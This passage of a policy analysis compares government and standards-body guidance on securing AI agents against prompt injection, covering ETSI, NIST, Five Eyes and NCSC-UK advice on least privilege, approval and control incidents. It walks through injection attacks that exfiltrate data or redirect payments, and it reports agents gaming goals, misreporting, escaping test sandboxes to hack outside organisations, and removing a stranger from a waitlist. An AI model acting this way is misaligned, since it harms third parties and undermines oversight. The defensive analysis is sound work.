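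In NCSC-UK's worked example, an SQL injection flaw has three root causes. The programmer built the command by pasting in user input, left in an unnecessary function and failed to clear some variables before use. The mitigations for the first two are of medium difficulty, but the third needs only input validation, which is easy. The agency calls the flaw unforgivable even though it was difficult to find, so neglecting one easy mitigation is enough to make a flaw unforgivable.

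The paper does not discuss prompt injection, but its scores can be applied to it. The first flaw to score is the one in the model itself. A new architecture that separated instructions from data would score 3 for feasibility, because no version yet offers a guarantee, and probably 3 for cost, because the developer would have to train a new model. Even if every developer understood the technique, the total would be 7, which counts as hard. The flaw is therefore forgivable by this measure, but it does not fit the definition perfectly, because prompt injection is neither subtle nor obscure. The candidate who hides a sentence in a CV needs no technical knowledge.

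The software around the model can still be designed securely. The scores in the table are NCSC-UK's, and the last column illustrates how a maker might apply each mitigation to an agent.

| Mitigation | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Possible use in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) | Refuse payments to accounts outside an approved list |
| Output encoding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) | Display links in the model's output as plain text |
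| Sandbox | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 (medium) | Run code the agent writes where it can't reach other files |
| Separation of privilege | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) | Keep payment tools away from the model that reads email |
| Secure architecture and design | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (hard) | Build the whole system on the dual LLM design |

Suppose an email assistant shows its answers in a web browser. An attacker sends an email that tells the model to include an image whose web address contains the user's confidential text. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends that text to the attacker. The leak has two causes. The model followed the attacker's instruction, which its developer could not have ruled out, and the assistant let the browser load an address that the model had written, which output encoding would have prevented. By the logic of the worked example, the second cause makes the leak unforgivable,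 even though prompt injection has no cure.

The verdict reflects the maker's fault and has little to do with how dangerous the flaw is. NCSC-UK leaves severity and the product's role to further research, so a flaw rated forgivable in an agent that can make payments may do far more damage than one rated unforgivable in a tool that scores CVs. The scores also assume that the maker applies the mitigation at the start of development. Adding it later costs much more, which matters for companies now adding language models to products they designed years ago.

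### Whether a flawed component makes the product insecure

A strict reading of the 2023 announcement rules out many agents. If makers may ship only secure products, and a secure product contains no class of flaw that attackers already exploit, then an agent that reads untrusted content is insecure by definition. The alert on SQL injection supports this reading because it aims to eliminate an entire class of flaw.

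However, this is an inference from the wording that the agencies themselves have not drawn. CISA, the NSA, NCSC-UK and their Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts all signed the 2023 text. Three years later, the Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to use agents for low-risk tasks, which would be odd advice if they thought no such product should be sold. David C comes closest to the strict position, but only for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

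One reply to the strict reading is that all systems contain vulnerabilities, as NCSC-UK's January paper states, citing an industry average of about one defect per thousand lines of code. The 2023 definition also requires only reasonable protection. But unlike an ordinary bug, which an attacker first has to find and the maker can usually repair afterwards, prompt injection is a flaw that the attacker knows about in advance and the maker cannot repair.

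A better reply is that engineers often build secure systems from insecure parts. Bank customers, for example, log in over networks that strangers may be watching, but encryption protects their passwords, so the bank does not have to secure every network. The deterministic safeguards that David C recommends apply the same idea to agents. If they block every seriously harmful action, an injection can do only limited harm, and the product may be acceptably secure even though the model is not. NCSC-UK's paper calls a vulnerability "non-exploitable" if, for example, other mitigations prevent attackers from exploiting it, and suggests that such a vulnerability is arguably not a security risk.

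The comparison with encryption makes agents look safer than they are, though, because encryption protects everything the customer sends, while the safeguards around a model block only the actions that a designer thought to block. They do not stop a hijacked agent from giving its user a false summary. NCSC-UK notes a similar limit to sandboxes, which contain damage to the operating system but may leave the rest of the application open to compromise.

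Limiting the consequences can also shift work back to the customer. For example, a developer might sell an agent with access to a company's whole mailbox and advise the buyer to restrict that access. A large bank may have engineers who can do that, but a dentist's practice does not. The agencies set out to end this arrangement in 2023, when they asked makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes.

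The two positions are easier to reconcile if the maker has to supply the bounds. A buyer can then ask what an attacker who fully controlled the model's output could do with the product in its default settings. If the worst outcome is a wrong score for one job applicant, and the recruiter can accept that, the product meets the 2023 definition reasonably well. If the attacker could read and send any email in the company, the product does not meet it, however rarely attacks succeed. By this test, many narrow agents could be secure by design, but most general-purpose agents with broad access could not, so the strict reading gives the right result for them.

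### From principle to European Standard

The agencies applied secure by design to AI in November 2023, in the joint *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. NCSC-UK and CISA led the guidelines, which cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In January 2025 the British government turned similar advice into its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which has 13 principles and adds an end-of-life stage. Britain took the code to ETSI, which published the technical specification TS 104 223 that April. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* counts 13 core principles in the specification and 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track.

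ETSI then revised the specification and adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, the day David C's post appeared. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and the UK code. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers to the UK code as "the voluntary Code" in its definition of end-users.

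The change of status mainly affects national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies still do not have to follow EN 304 223. In *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind the standard, so there is no sign that following it brings the legal presumption of compliance that some European standards carry.

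ETSI's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation that claims to conform has to meet the requirements that apply to it but can depart from the recommendations. The provisions that matter most for prompt injection are these:

| Subject | What organisations "shall" do | What they "should" do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Analyse threats and manage risks, and do so again when a setting changes | Review regularly and cover attacks specific to AI |
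| Threats the developer cannot resolve | Developers tell operators, who tell end-users | Describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it |
| Hostile inputs | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks; check and sanitise inputs | Check that outputs do not give users unintended influence over the system |
| Documentation | Keep an audit trail covering design, models, datasets and prompts | Share design documents with operators; record guardrails and likely failures; log changes to system prompts |
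| Updates | Provide security updates where possible, with contingency plans where not | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
| End of life | Involve those who control the data; securely delete data and configuration details | No recommendation |

Prompt injection appears by name only in the introduction, which lists its indirect form among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The provisions do not mention agents either. The provision on threat modelling gives three examples of attacks to consider: data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad material in the training data, and model inversion and membership inference, which both extract information about that data. An organisation could model all three without considering what a malicious email might do to its agent. It would still have to manage the risks it found, but nothing in the standard would direct it to look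 for this one.

The ETSI standard comes closest to requiring the removal of a class of flaw where it requires developers and operators to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which includes prompt injection. No current language model reliably withstands such inputs, but the requirement applies to the whole system, which other software can protect. Elsewhere ETSI accepts that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls an organisation applies, and lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their tolerance for risk. The standard therefore relies on limiting the consequences of such flaws rather than removing them.

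Its most useful provision for this problem covers threats that developers cannot resolve. A developer that conforms must tell its customers that the model may follow hidden instructions, so that they can plan for it, and the customers must then tell their users. This provides the transparency that the agencies asked for in 2023, but a warning alone does much less for the customer's security, because it leaves the problem to people who are usually less able to deal with it. An end-user may learn that an assistant can be hijacked but have no setting they can change to prevent it.

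ETSI also requires operators who use a model or component that is not well documented or secured to justify the choice in writing, assess the risks and put mitigating controls in place. One justification it gives as an example is that no other supplier existed. An operator could plausibly give that reason for any current language model, since all of them are open to prompt injection, so the duty to add controls matters more here than the duty to justify the choice.

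ETSI's end-of-life provisions require an organisation that retires a model or system to delete its data and configuration details securely. ETSI sets no minimum support period and does not require anyone to withdraw an agent because it has a flaw that cannot be fixed. It also does not mention cancelling a retired agent's access to other systems, although an account that can still release payments may be more dangerous than leftover data.

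No public authority checks any of this. ETSI has a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity, but EN 304 223 does not specify who should do it. It recommends using independent security testers. It also requires organisations that rely on an outside provider to investigate that provider, and recommends that they make sure the provider follows the standard. In practice, customers will probably do most of the checking, particularly those that write the standard into their contracts. An assessor can easily check whether a developer has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, but will find it much harder to judge whether an agent can "withstand" attack, because the standard gives no test and no acceptable failure rate.

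ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for AI across its whole life cycle. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, have also been preparing a cybersecurity standard to support the AI Act. The act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the protective measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. This wording leaves room for a system with a flawed model but good safeguards, and the standard should eventually clarify which measures are appropriate. The two ISO/IEC standards that ETSI cites are more general. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security in any organisation.

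### NIST's unfinished documents

The United States has no equivalent of EN 304 223. NIST is instead adapting its general cybersecurity documents to AI. This should eventually produce more detailed advice, but most of the parts about agents do not exist yet.

The broadest of these documents is the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for, to AI. The profile divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. An organisation would use it to decide which outcomes to work on first. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft, and NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft during 2026, but none appears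 to have come out by early December.

The control overlays are more specific. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, one control requires an organisation to review users' privileges at an interval it chooses, and an overlay for agents could set that interval to a week.

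NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. The following January, NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications. In October 2026 it renamed the project to comply with the president's order on "super intelligence". *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as proposed use cases at that point, with no draft of either. A federal agency that wants to secure an agent therefore has to adapt the general catalogue itself.

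The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the NIST centre now called CAISSI launched on 17 February 2026, covers more than security. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative will support industry-led standards, help develop open-source protocols for communication between agents, and research agent security and identity. NIST says it is concerned that companies will be slow to adopt agents they don't trust or can't connect to other systems, and it also wants to cement American dominance of the technology. It asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agent identity by 2 April, and planned to start meeting with particular industries in April.

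Work on identity has continued since then. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for systems that manage those identities. Identity matters to the confused deputy problem because software can check whom an agent is acting for only if each request carries a reliable record of that person. Even such a record would not show whether the agent made a payment because the person wanted it or because of a hidden sentence in an email.

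NIST has also made progress with vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), published on 9 November, is a draft of a new edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and it has a separate index of these attacks. The taxonomy imposes no requirements, but NIST intends it to inform later standards and practice guides. Those documents could then name indirect prompt injection in their provisions, which ETSI's standard does not do. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

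## Least privilege and human approval

ETSI's standard requires AI systems to withstand attack but does not specify how, and NIST has yet to draft its overlays for agents. Organisations that want specific safeguards can find them in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners published in May 2026. Much of the guidance is about limiting the damage after something goes wrong. The agencies rely heavily on least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. They also want a person to approve the most consequential actions.

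### Five categories of risk

The Five Eyes agencies sort the risks into five categories. One is privilege risk, which comes from giving an agent more access than it needs. For example, a calendar assistant might be able to read everyone's meetings when it only needs its user's.

Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent checks permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the stored result from then on. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool connected to the agent can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

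Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, either because they pursue a goal in a harmful way or because an attacker manipulates them. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. One agent may invent an answer that the next accepts as fact, or a small planning flaw may make agents hand a task back and forth until the system runs out of resources. Accountability risks concern the difficulty of tracing the cause of a failure. If several agents contributed to a mistaken payment and each has only a partial log, investigators may be unable to establish which one caused it.

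A single attack can fall into several categories. For example, a malicious instruction in an email exploits an agent's behaviour, but the harm depends on that agent's privileges and on which other agents trust it. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist for designers than as a way to classify incidents.

### The procurement agent, step by step

The procurement agent in the agencies' confused deputy example also shows how the controls work together. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses.

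The attacker can send requests through the tool without breaking into the finance system, because the agent carries them out with its own permissions. For example, the attacker could have the agent replace a supplier's bank details in a contract and then approve a payment to the new account. These actions look like an authorised agent's normal work in the logs, which delays detection.

The table matches each stage of the attack with controls from the guidance. The last column gives the risk that is likely to remain.

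| Stage | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives broad access | Minimum permissions, with extra access only when a task needs it | The agent still needs some access to money and contracts |
| The attacker compromises a tool | List of approved tools and versions, verified regularly | An attacker may compromise an approved tool between checks |
| The tool sends the agent instructions | Validation of tool responses | The attacker may find wording that passes |
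| The agent requests a payment | Authorisation check on every call | A harmful payment may satisfy the rules |
| The payment is about to go out | Human approval | The approver may be careless or misinformed |
| Other agents rely on the result | Boundaries between agents and validation of outputs | False information may look valid |
| Investigators look for the cause | Detailed logs that the agent cannot alter | The money may already be gone |

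Some of the best-known controls would do little to stop this attack. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and they want credentials to expire when a job is complete. These measures make it harder to impersonate an agent or use a stolen key, and they help the organisation find and switch off the right agent. But in this scenario the real agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

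Checking authorisation on every call can stop the fraudulent payment if the rules are specific enough. The agencies recommend a central "policy decision point", software that allows or refuses each request. If its only rule is that the procurement agent may pay suppliers, the payment goes through. If it also requires a matching purchase order and a bank account that staff have already verified, it refuses the payment regardless of what text led the model to request it. The agent must not be able to edit the list of verified accounts, because an attacker could then have it add a fraudulent one.

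The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands. A finance system could then require every payment to belong to a task signed by an authorised buyer. The signature would prove that the buyer had requested the task, but not that a given payment served the task's purpose.

Isolation limits how far an attack spreads, for example by denying the procurement agent access to payroll. The damage is also shorter-lived when actions are reversible. Staff can restore an old version of a contract if the system keeps one, but they often can't recover a bank transfer. Holding payments for a day before releasing them makes them easier to reverse.

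Limits like these let the organisation quantify part of the residual risk. Suppose the agent may pay verified suppliers up to £500 at a time and £2,000 a day without approval, and staff check the accounts every five working days. An attacker who controlled the agent and was working with one of those suppliers could take at most £10,000 before the next check. A finance director can decide whether to accept that potential loss. No similar cap applies to the harm from leaked information, because one email could reveal a competitor's prices or the terms of a confidential contract.

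### Dropping to the privileges of whoever wrote the text

In the NCSC-UK post, David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than a person has while it is working on that person's text. A model that reads emails from outsiders should therefore not have access to privileged tools, since nobody would give those outsiders such access. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* similarly recommends that the functions available to a model change with the data it receives.

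Suppose the procurement agent starts work for a buyer who may read all contracts and approve payments. It then opens an email from a vendor, which may only submit invoices and ask about its own orders. Under the rule, the agent loses access to the other contracts and to the payment tool for the rest of that run. A hidden instruction to approve a payment has no effect because the agent can no longer make one. If the agent reads emails from two vendors, it should keep only the privileges that both vendors have. Otherwise, one vendor could use its email to gain access to the other's orders.

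Applied strictly, the rule prevents the agent from paying the invoice it has just read, so the designer has to divide the job. One model reads the email and extracts the invoice number and the amount, ordinary software compares them with the purchase order, and a separate process that never receives the email makes the payment. CaMeL automates a similar division.

The rule also leaves some practical problems to the designer. If a buyer forwards a vendor's email, the text is untrusted even though the buyer is trusted. If the agent saves a note about the email in its memory, the restriction has to apply to the note too, or a later run may treat the vendor's words as trusted. If the agent has already loaded a competitor's prices when it opens the email, the prices stay in the prompt even if it loses access to the price file, and they could end up in its reply to the vendor. The agent therefore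 has to either read the untrusted text in a fresh session or lose its ability to send anything out.

That last problem is why read-only access can be dangerous. In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, Heaton (2026) explains that an agent can leak data if it can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections. The data can leave in a web address, as with the email assistant's image link. Even fetching a page can have side effects, such as triggering a password reset. Heaton recommends a list of approved destinations, which would block a leak to a stranger's website but not one to an approved vendor's.

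### How the European, Singaporean and British advice compares

The August 2025 paper by BSI and ANSSI has six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. In its summary of the paper, ANSSI calls for limited access rights, human supervision, and transparent decision-making. In November, BSI published a separate guide to hidden instructions. According to *BSI*, a blog post by the German company ayedo, the guide's suggested starting measures include minimising the privileges of the model's actions, labelling data and actions, and structuring prompts.

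Singapore has two voluntary documents. In the more technical one, a draft addendum of October 2025, CSA asks system owners to map an agent's workflow, trace untrusted data through it and choose controls accordingly. This mapping is useful preparation for applying the privilege-drop rule. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Its four parts cover risk limits before deployment, meaningful human accountability, technical controls and end-user responsibilities. IMDA also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system too much, particularly when it has worked well before.

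NCSC-UK published two pieces in 2026. In the first, a summary of the Five Eyes guidance that New Business reprinted, the agency insists that people remain accountable for deploying an agent, for its access and for its actions. It advises organisations to decide who owns an agent and who can stop it, and to do so before connecting the agent to real systems. It considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions.

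The interim advice of 20 August is more specific. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, NCSC-UK wants organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then threat-model it and write down any red lines. NCSC-UK also says agents should always run in a sandbox, which limits the local and network resources they can reach. It describes four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, the agent can connect to anything. According to Heaton, the second level allows connections only to a list of approved destinations, and the third only to the model's service. At the highest, the model runs inside the sandbox with no outside connection. The procurement agent has to write to vendors, so it needs access to at least some approved destinations.

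NCSC-UK also suggests using a proxy, a program between the agent and the outside world, to add credentials to requests so that the agent never receives them. This prevents a hijacked agent from revealing a password but not from misusing the access it gives. Organisations should be able to halt an agent at once. Turner reports that this may mean cutting its network access and its link to the model as well as stopping the agent's program.

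| Issuer | Access | Containment | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI and ANSSI, Aug 2025 | Authentication, authorisation and limited rights | Sandboxing; restricted inputs and outputs | Supervision of critical decisions |
| CSA, draft, Oct 2025 | Least privilege for agents and tools | Controls chosen by tracing untrusted data | Approval of high-risk actions |
| IMDA, Jan 2026 | Limits on tools and data before deployment | Limits on autonomy; gradual rollout | Approval at significant checkpoints; checks that oversight works |
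| Five Eyes agencies, May 2026 | Separate identities, short-lived credentials, approved tools, a check on every call | Isolation, segmentation and rollback | Prior approval of high-impact actions |
| NCSC-UK, Aug 2026 | Separate identities, short-lived credentials, network access denied by default where possible | Sandbox for every agent; immediate halt | Depends on the consequences; oversight of higher-risk uses |

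None of the issuers in the table legally requires these measures. They broadly agree on access and containment but differ more on human involvement. The Five Eyes agencies want prior approval for every high-impact action. In its August advice, NCSC-UK distinguishes systems where people approve actions beforehand ("human in the loop"), systems where they watch and can intervene ("human on the loop"), and systems that run without human review. It lets organisations choose based on how much harm the agent could do, but recommends oversight for higher-risk uses.

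### The disagreement about filters

The Five Eyes agencies recommend filtering for prompt injection and analysing a text's meaning to detect malicious instructions. David C, writing for NCSC-UK, is wary of filters that block known phrases and warns readers about products that claim to "stop" injection. NCSC-UK also co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, so an organisation that follows British advice has to reconcile the two.

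The Five Eyes agencies' position and David C's are partly compatible. The agencies claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" common risks, and David C does not object to products whose makers understand that their products reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. The agencies also recommend deny lists as hard constraints on agents. A list of forbidden actions, such as deleting a database, does not have the weakness David C describes, because rewording an email does not change the action the software blocks. Such a list can still miss an action nobody thought to forbid, so a list of permitted actions is usually safer.

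The greater difference is in priorities. David C puts deterministic safeguards first and treats detection as a way to make attacks harder. The Five Eyes agencies list filters alongside dozens of other measures without ranking them, which gives little help to a small organisation that can implement only a few. David C's order is better for an agent that can move money, because a filter that misses one malicious email in a hundred still leaves the payment tool exposed to that email. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, one filter also reduced the ordinary work the agent completed by about two-fifths.

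A similar problem affects the Five Eyes proposal to have agents check each other. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If all the agents use the same model and read the same email, one hidden sentence may mislead them all. The checks are more independent if the reviewing agent sees only the proposed action and the relevant purchase order.

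### Whether human approval works

The Five Eyes agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise a hijacked agent could decide that a payment was routine and not ask. The organisation has to enforce these approval rules in software. NCSC-UK's August advice includes instructing the agent when to stop and seek approval, but a hijacked agent may ignore those instructions, and NCSC-UK also warns against relying on prompts alone.

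Approval also works only if people pay attention, and they may not. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. An organisation can measure attention better by mixing harmful test requests with the real ones and recording how often people refuse them.

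Research on web browsers suggests that people do heed security warnings, but that how often they do so depends heavily on the warning's design. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but a third of Firefox's. In both browsers, they clicked through less than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software. The comparison with agents is imperfect because a browser warning appears when the software detects a possible problem, whereas an agent may ask permission for every ordinary step.

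Attackers can deliberately exploit approval fatigue. In 2022, an intruder with an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, sending the contractor repeated approval requests until the contractor accepted one. A hijacked agent that can repeat a refused request could use the same tactic. Organisations can prevent this by limiting repeat requests and pausing the agent after a refusal.

The more approval requests an agent sends, the less time a reviewer can give each one. Reviewing 200 requests a day at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. If there were only five requests, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each in the same time, enough to phone a supplier about a change of bank details. Approval is therefore most useful when ordinary software has already handled the routine cases. Anthropic found in 2025 that sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal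 use, because the agent could work freely within fixed limits.

If the hijacked model writes the approval request, it can mislead even an attentive reviewer, for example by describing a payment to a new account as a routine renewal. The software should instead build the request from the actual tool call and show the payee, the amount and whether the account has changed. Training can also help. *Cyber roundup*, from ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, recommends role-based training with AI scenarios that staff may face in their daily work.

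Some actions should be blocked even if a user approves them. NVIDIA advises companies to do this when an agent tries to write to sensitive files outside its workspace, but to let users approve writes to other files outside it. For the procurement agent, the equivalent would be a payment system that refuses to pay any account that staff have not verified through a separate process, so that a tired approver cannot authorise the fraud with one click.

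Monitoring an agent with the option to intervene is a weaker safeguard than requiring approval beforehand when its actions are fast and irreversible. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them. A supervisor may have time to stop an agent that is slowly reorganising files, but a bank transfer may be complete before anyone notices.

### What least privilege costs

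The procurement agent's owner gave it broad access to reduce friction, and the controls put some of that friction back. According to Turner, NCSC-UK considers a disconnected environment with pre-downloaded tools and information the most robust choice for particularly risky work. But someone has to predict what the agent will need. A programming agent that unexpectedly needs another software library has to stop, and a procurement agent without web access can't look for a new supplier.

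NCSC-UK's alternative is a proxy that sends connections outside the agreed limits to a person for approval. This restores some of the lost usefulness but creates more approval requests. If the limits are too tight, the reviewer receives so many requests that approval becomes a formality. An organisation may get better results by permanently allowing a few common, low-risk connections than by requiring approval for each one. It can also split the work between several narrow agents, but someone then has to maintain a separate identity and permissions for each.

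Users also tend to loosen controls as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many of them monitor it instead of approving each action. Relying on monitoring can be reasonable for code that a programmer will review later, but would be risky for payments.

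The Five Eyes agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and NCSC-UK suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people can watch, before allowing work at night or at weekends. Months without an incident show that the agent does its normal job reliably, but they are much weaker evidence that it resists prompt injection, because attackers may not have tried it yet. Before raising the procurement agent's payment limit, its operator would learn more by sending it malicious invoices and checking which payments the finance system let through.

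## Agents that break their limits without an attacker

An agent can break its operator's limits even when nobody is attacking it. By late 2026, this problem had its own security guidance and a US definition. The definition excludes anything caused by a prompt injection, so anyone investigating an agent's strange behaviour must first find out whether a prompt injection caused it.

### How the subject entered security guidance

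The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 describes specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. For example, an agent might disable security updates to maximise uptime. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), unexpected actions are more likely when instructions are ambiguous, boundaries are poorly enforced and agents can exploit software flaws. The guidance also covers deceptive behaviour, in which an agent misleads the people who rely on it. The uptime agent might report that every device was fully up to date, and an operator who relied on those reports would not notice the missing updates.

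Until then, US incident planning had mostly treated AI systems as targets for attackers. In 2024 CISA gathered more than 50 experts to rehearse their response to an AI incident. SecurityWeek reported that the exercise covered incidents that jeopardise an AI system, other systems it enables, or information stored on any of them. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for preparations in case AI systems fail, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026. But NIST's working definition at that time, which it shared with CISA's incident playbook, still had AI as the "victim or target", according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026).

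The incidents of that summer did not fit this definition. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published a definition for such cases.

### What counts as a control incident

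NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

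A near-miss is an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. If the procurement agent tried to pay an unverified account without anyone telling it to, and the finance system blocked the payment, the operator could reasonably record a near-miss.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. The agencies explain in a footnote that actions resulting from a prompt injection count as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built in. If an agent pays a stranger because a criminal hid an instruction in an email, the payment counts as instructed. The same payment is uninstructed if the agent made it in a misguided attempt to clear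 a backlog of invoices. The agencies probably left attacks out because organisations already have procedures for them.

A second footnote compares "control incident" with "cybersecurity incident" as US law defines it. The statute covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violations, of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. The agencies say that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but one that moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation may cause only a control incident.

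The contrast is less clear than the footnote implies. An agent that ignores its operator's security policy arguably commits a violation under the second part of the statute, even if it has no target. Because the statute also covers imminent threats, an event that is only a near-miss under the new definition may already be a full cybersecurity incident under the statute.

In its summary, the NSA describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under this wording, an email that hijacks an agent could cause a control incident, because the user never intended the result. An escape with no effect outside the laboratory might not count, although the formal definition includes it. Two companies could therefore keep quite different records if one used the summary and the other used the formal definition.

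### Applying the definition

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported an incident that *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) calls Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack. Andrew, who works for an AI company, had asked the open-source agent OpenClaw, running Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. According to a Chinese account of the ABC story, *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (紫牛新闻, 2026), he was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes far earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed the first customer on the waiting list, which moved Andrew up to third. When he told it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't and that the customer would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

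Andrew had asked the agent for a result, but not to remove another customer. It makes more sense to treat the removal as the agent's own action, because if an instruction to reach a goal covered every possible means, almost everything an agent did would count as instructed. ASD took a similar view. According to GovTech Review, it linked the case to goal misalignment and noted that the user had not explicitly approved the action.

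It is harder to say whose limits the agent broke. The definition refers to the operator's limits, but Andrew, the operator, had apparently set none. The event therefore counts as a control incident only if it broke an implicit limit, such as the expectation that a booking assistant will leave other customers alone. If Andrew had told the agent to use any means available, there might have been no control incident, but the other customer would still have lost the place. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the US practices for leaving victims exposed. The definition is open to the same criticism because it measures a breach by the operator's limits, not by harm to others. The statutory definition fits the gym's case better, since the agent changed the gym's records without authority, whatever Andrew wanted.

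One lost place on a waiting list also may not be "significant". The agencies set no threshold and list severity scores as future work.

The OpenAI case is more straightforward. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An agent went beyond the limits OpenAI had set for its tests, so this was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude gained access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Demir (2026, *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi*). The operator of such a test may well instruct the model to attack something, so an investigator has to ask whether the instruction covered that particular target as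 well as that kind of action.

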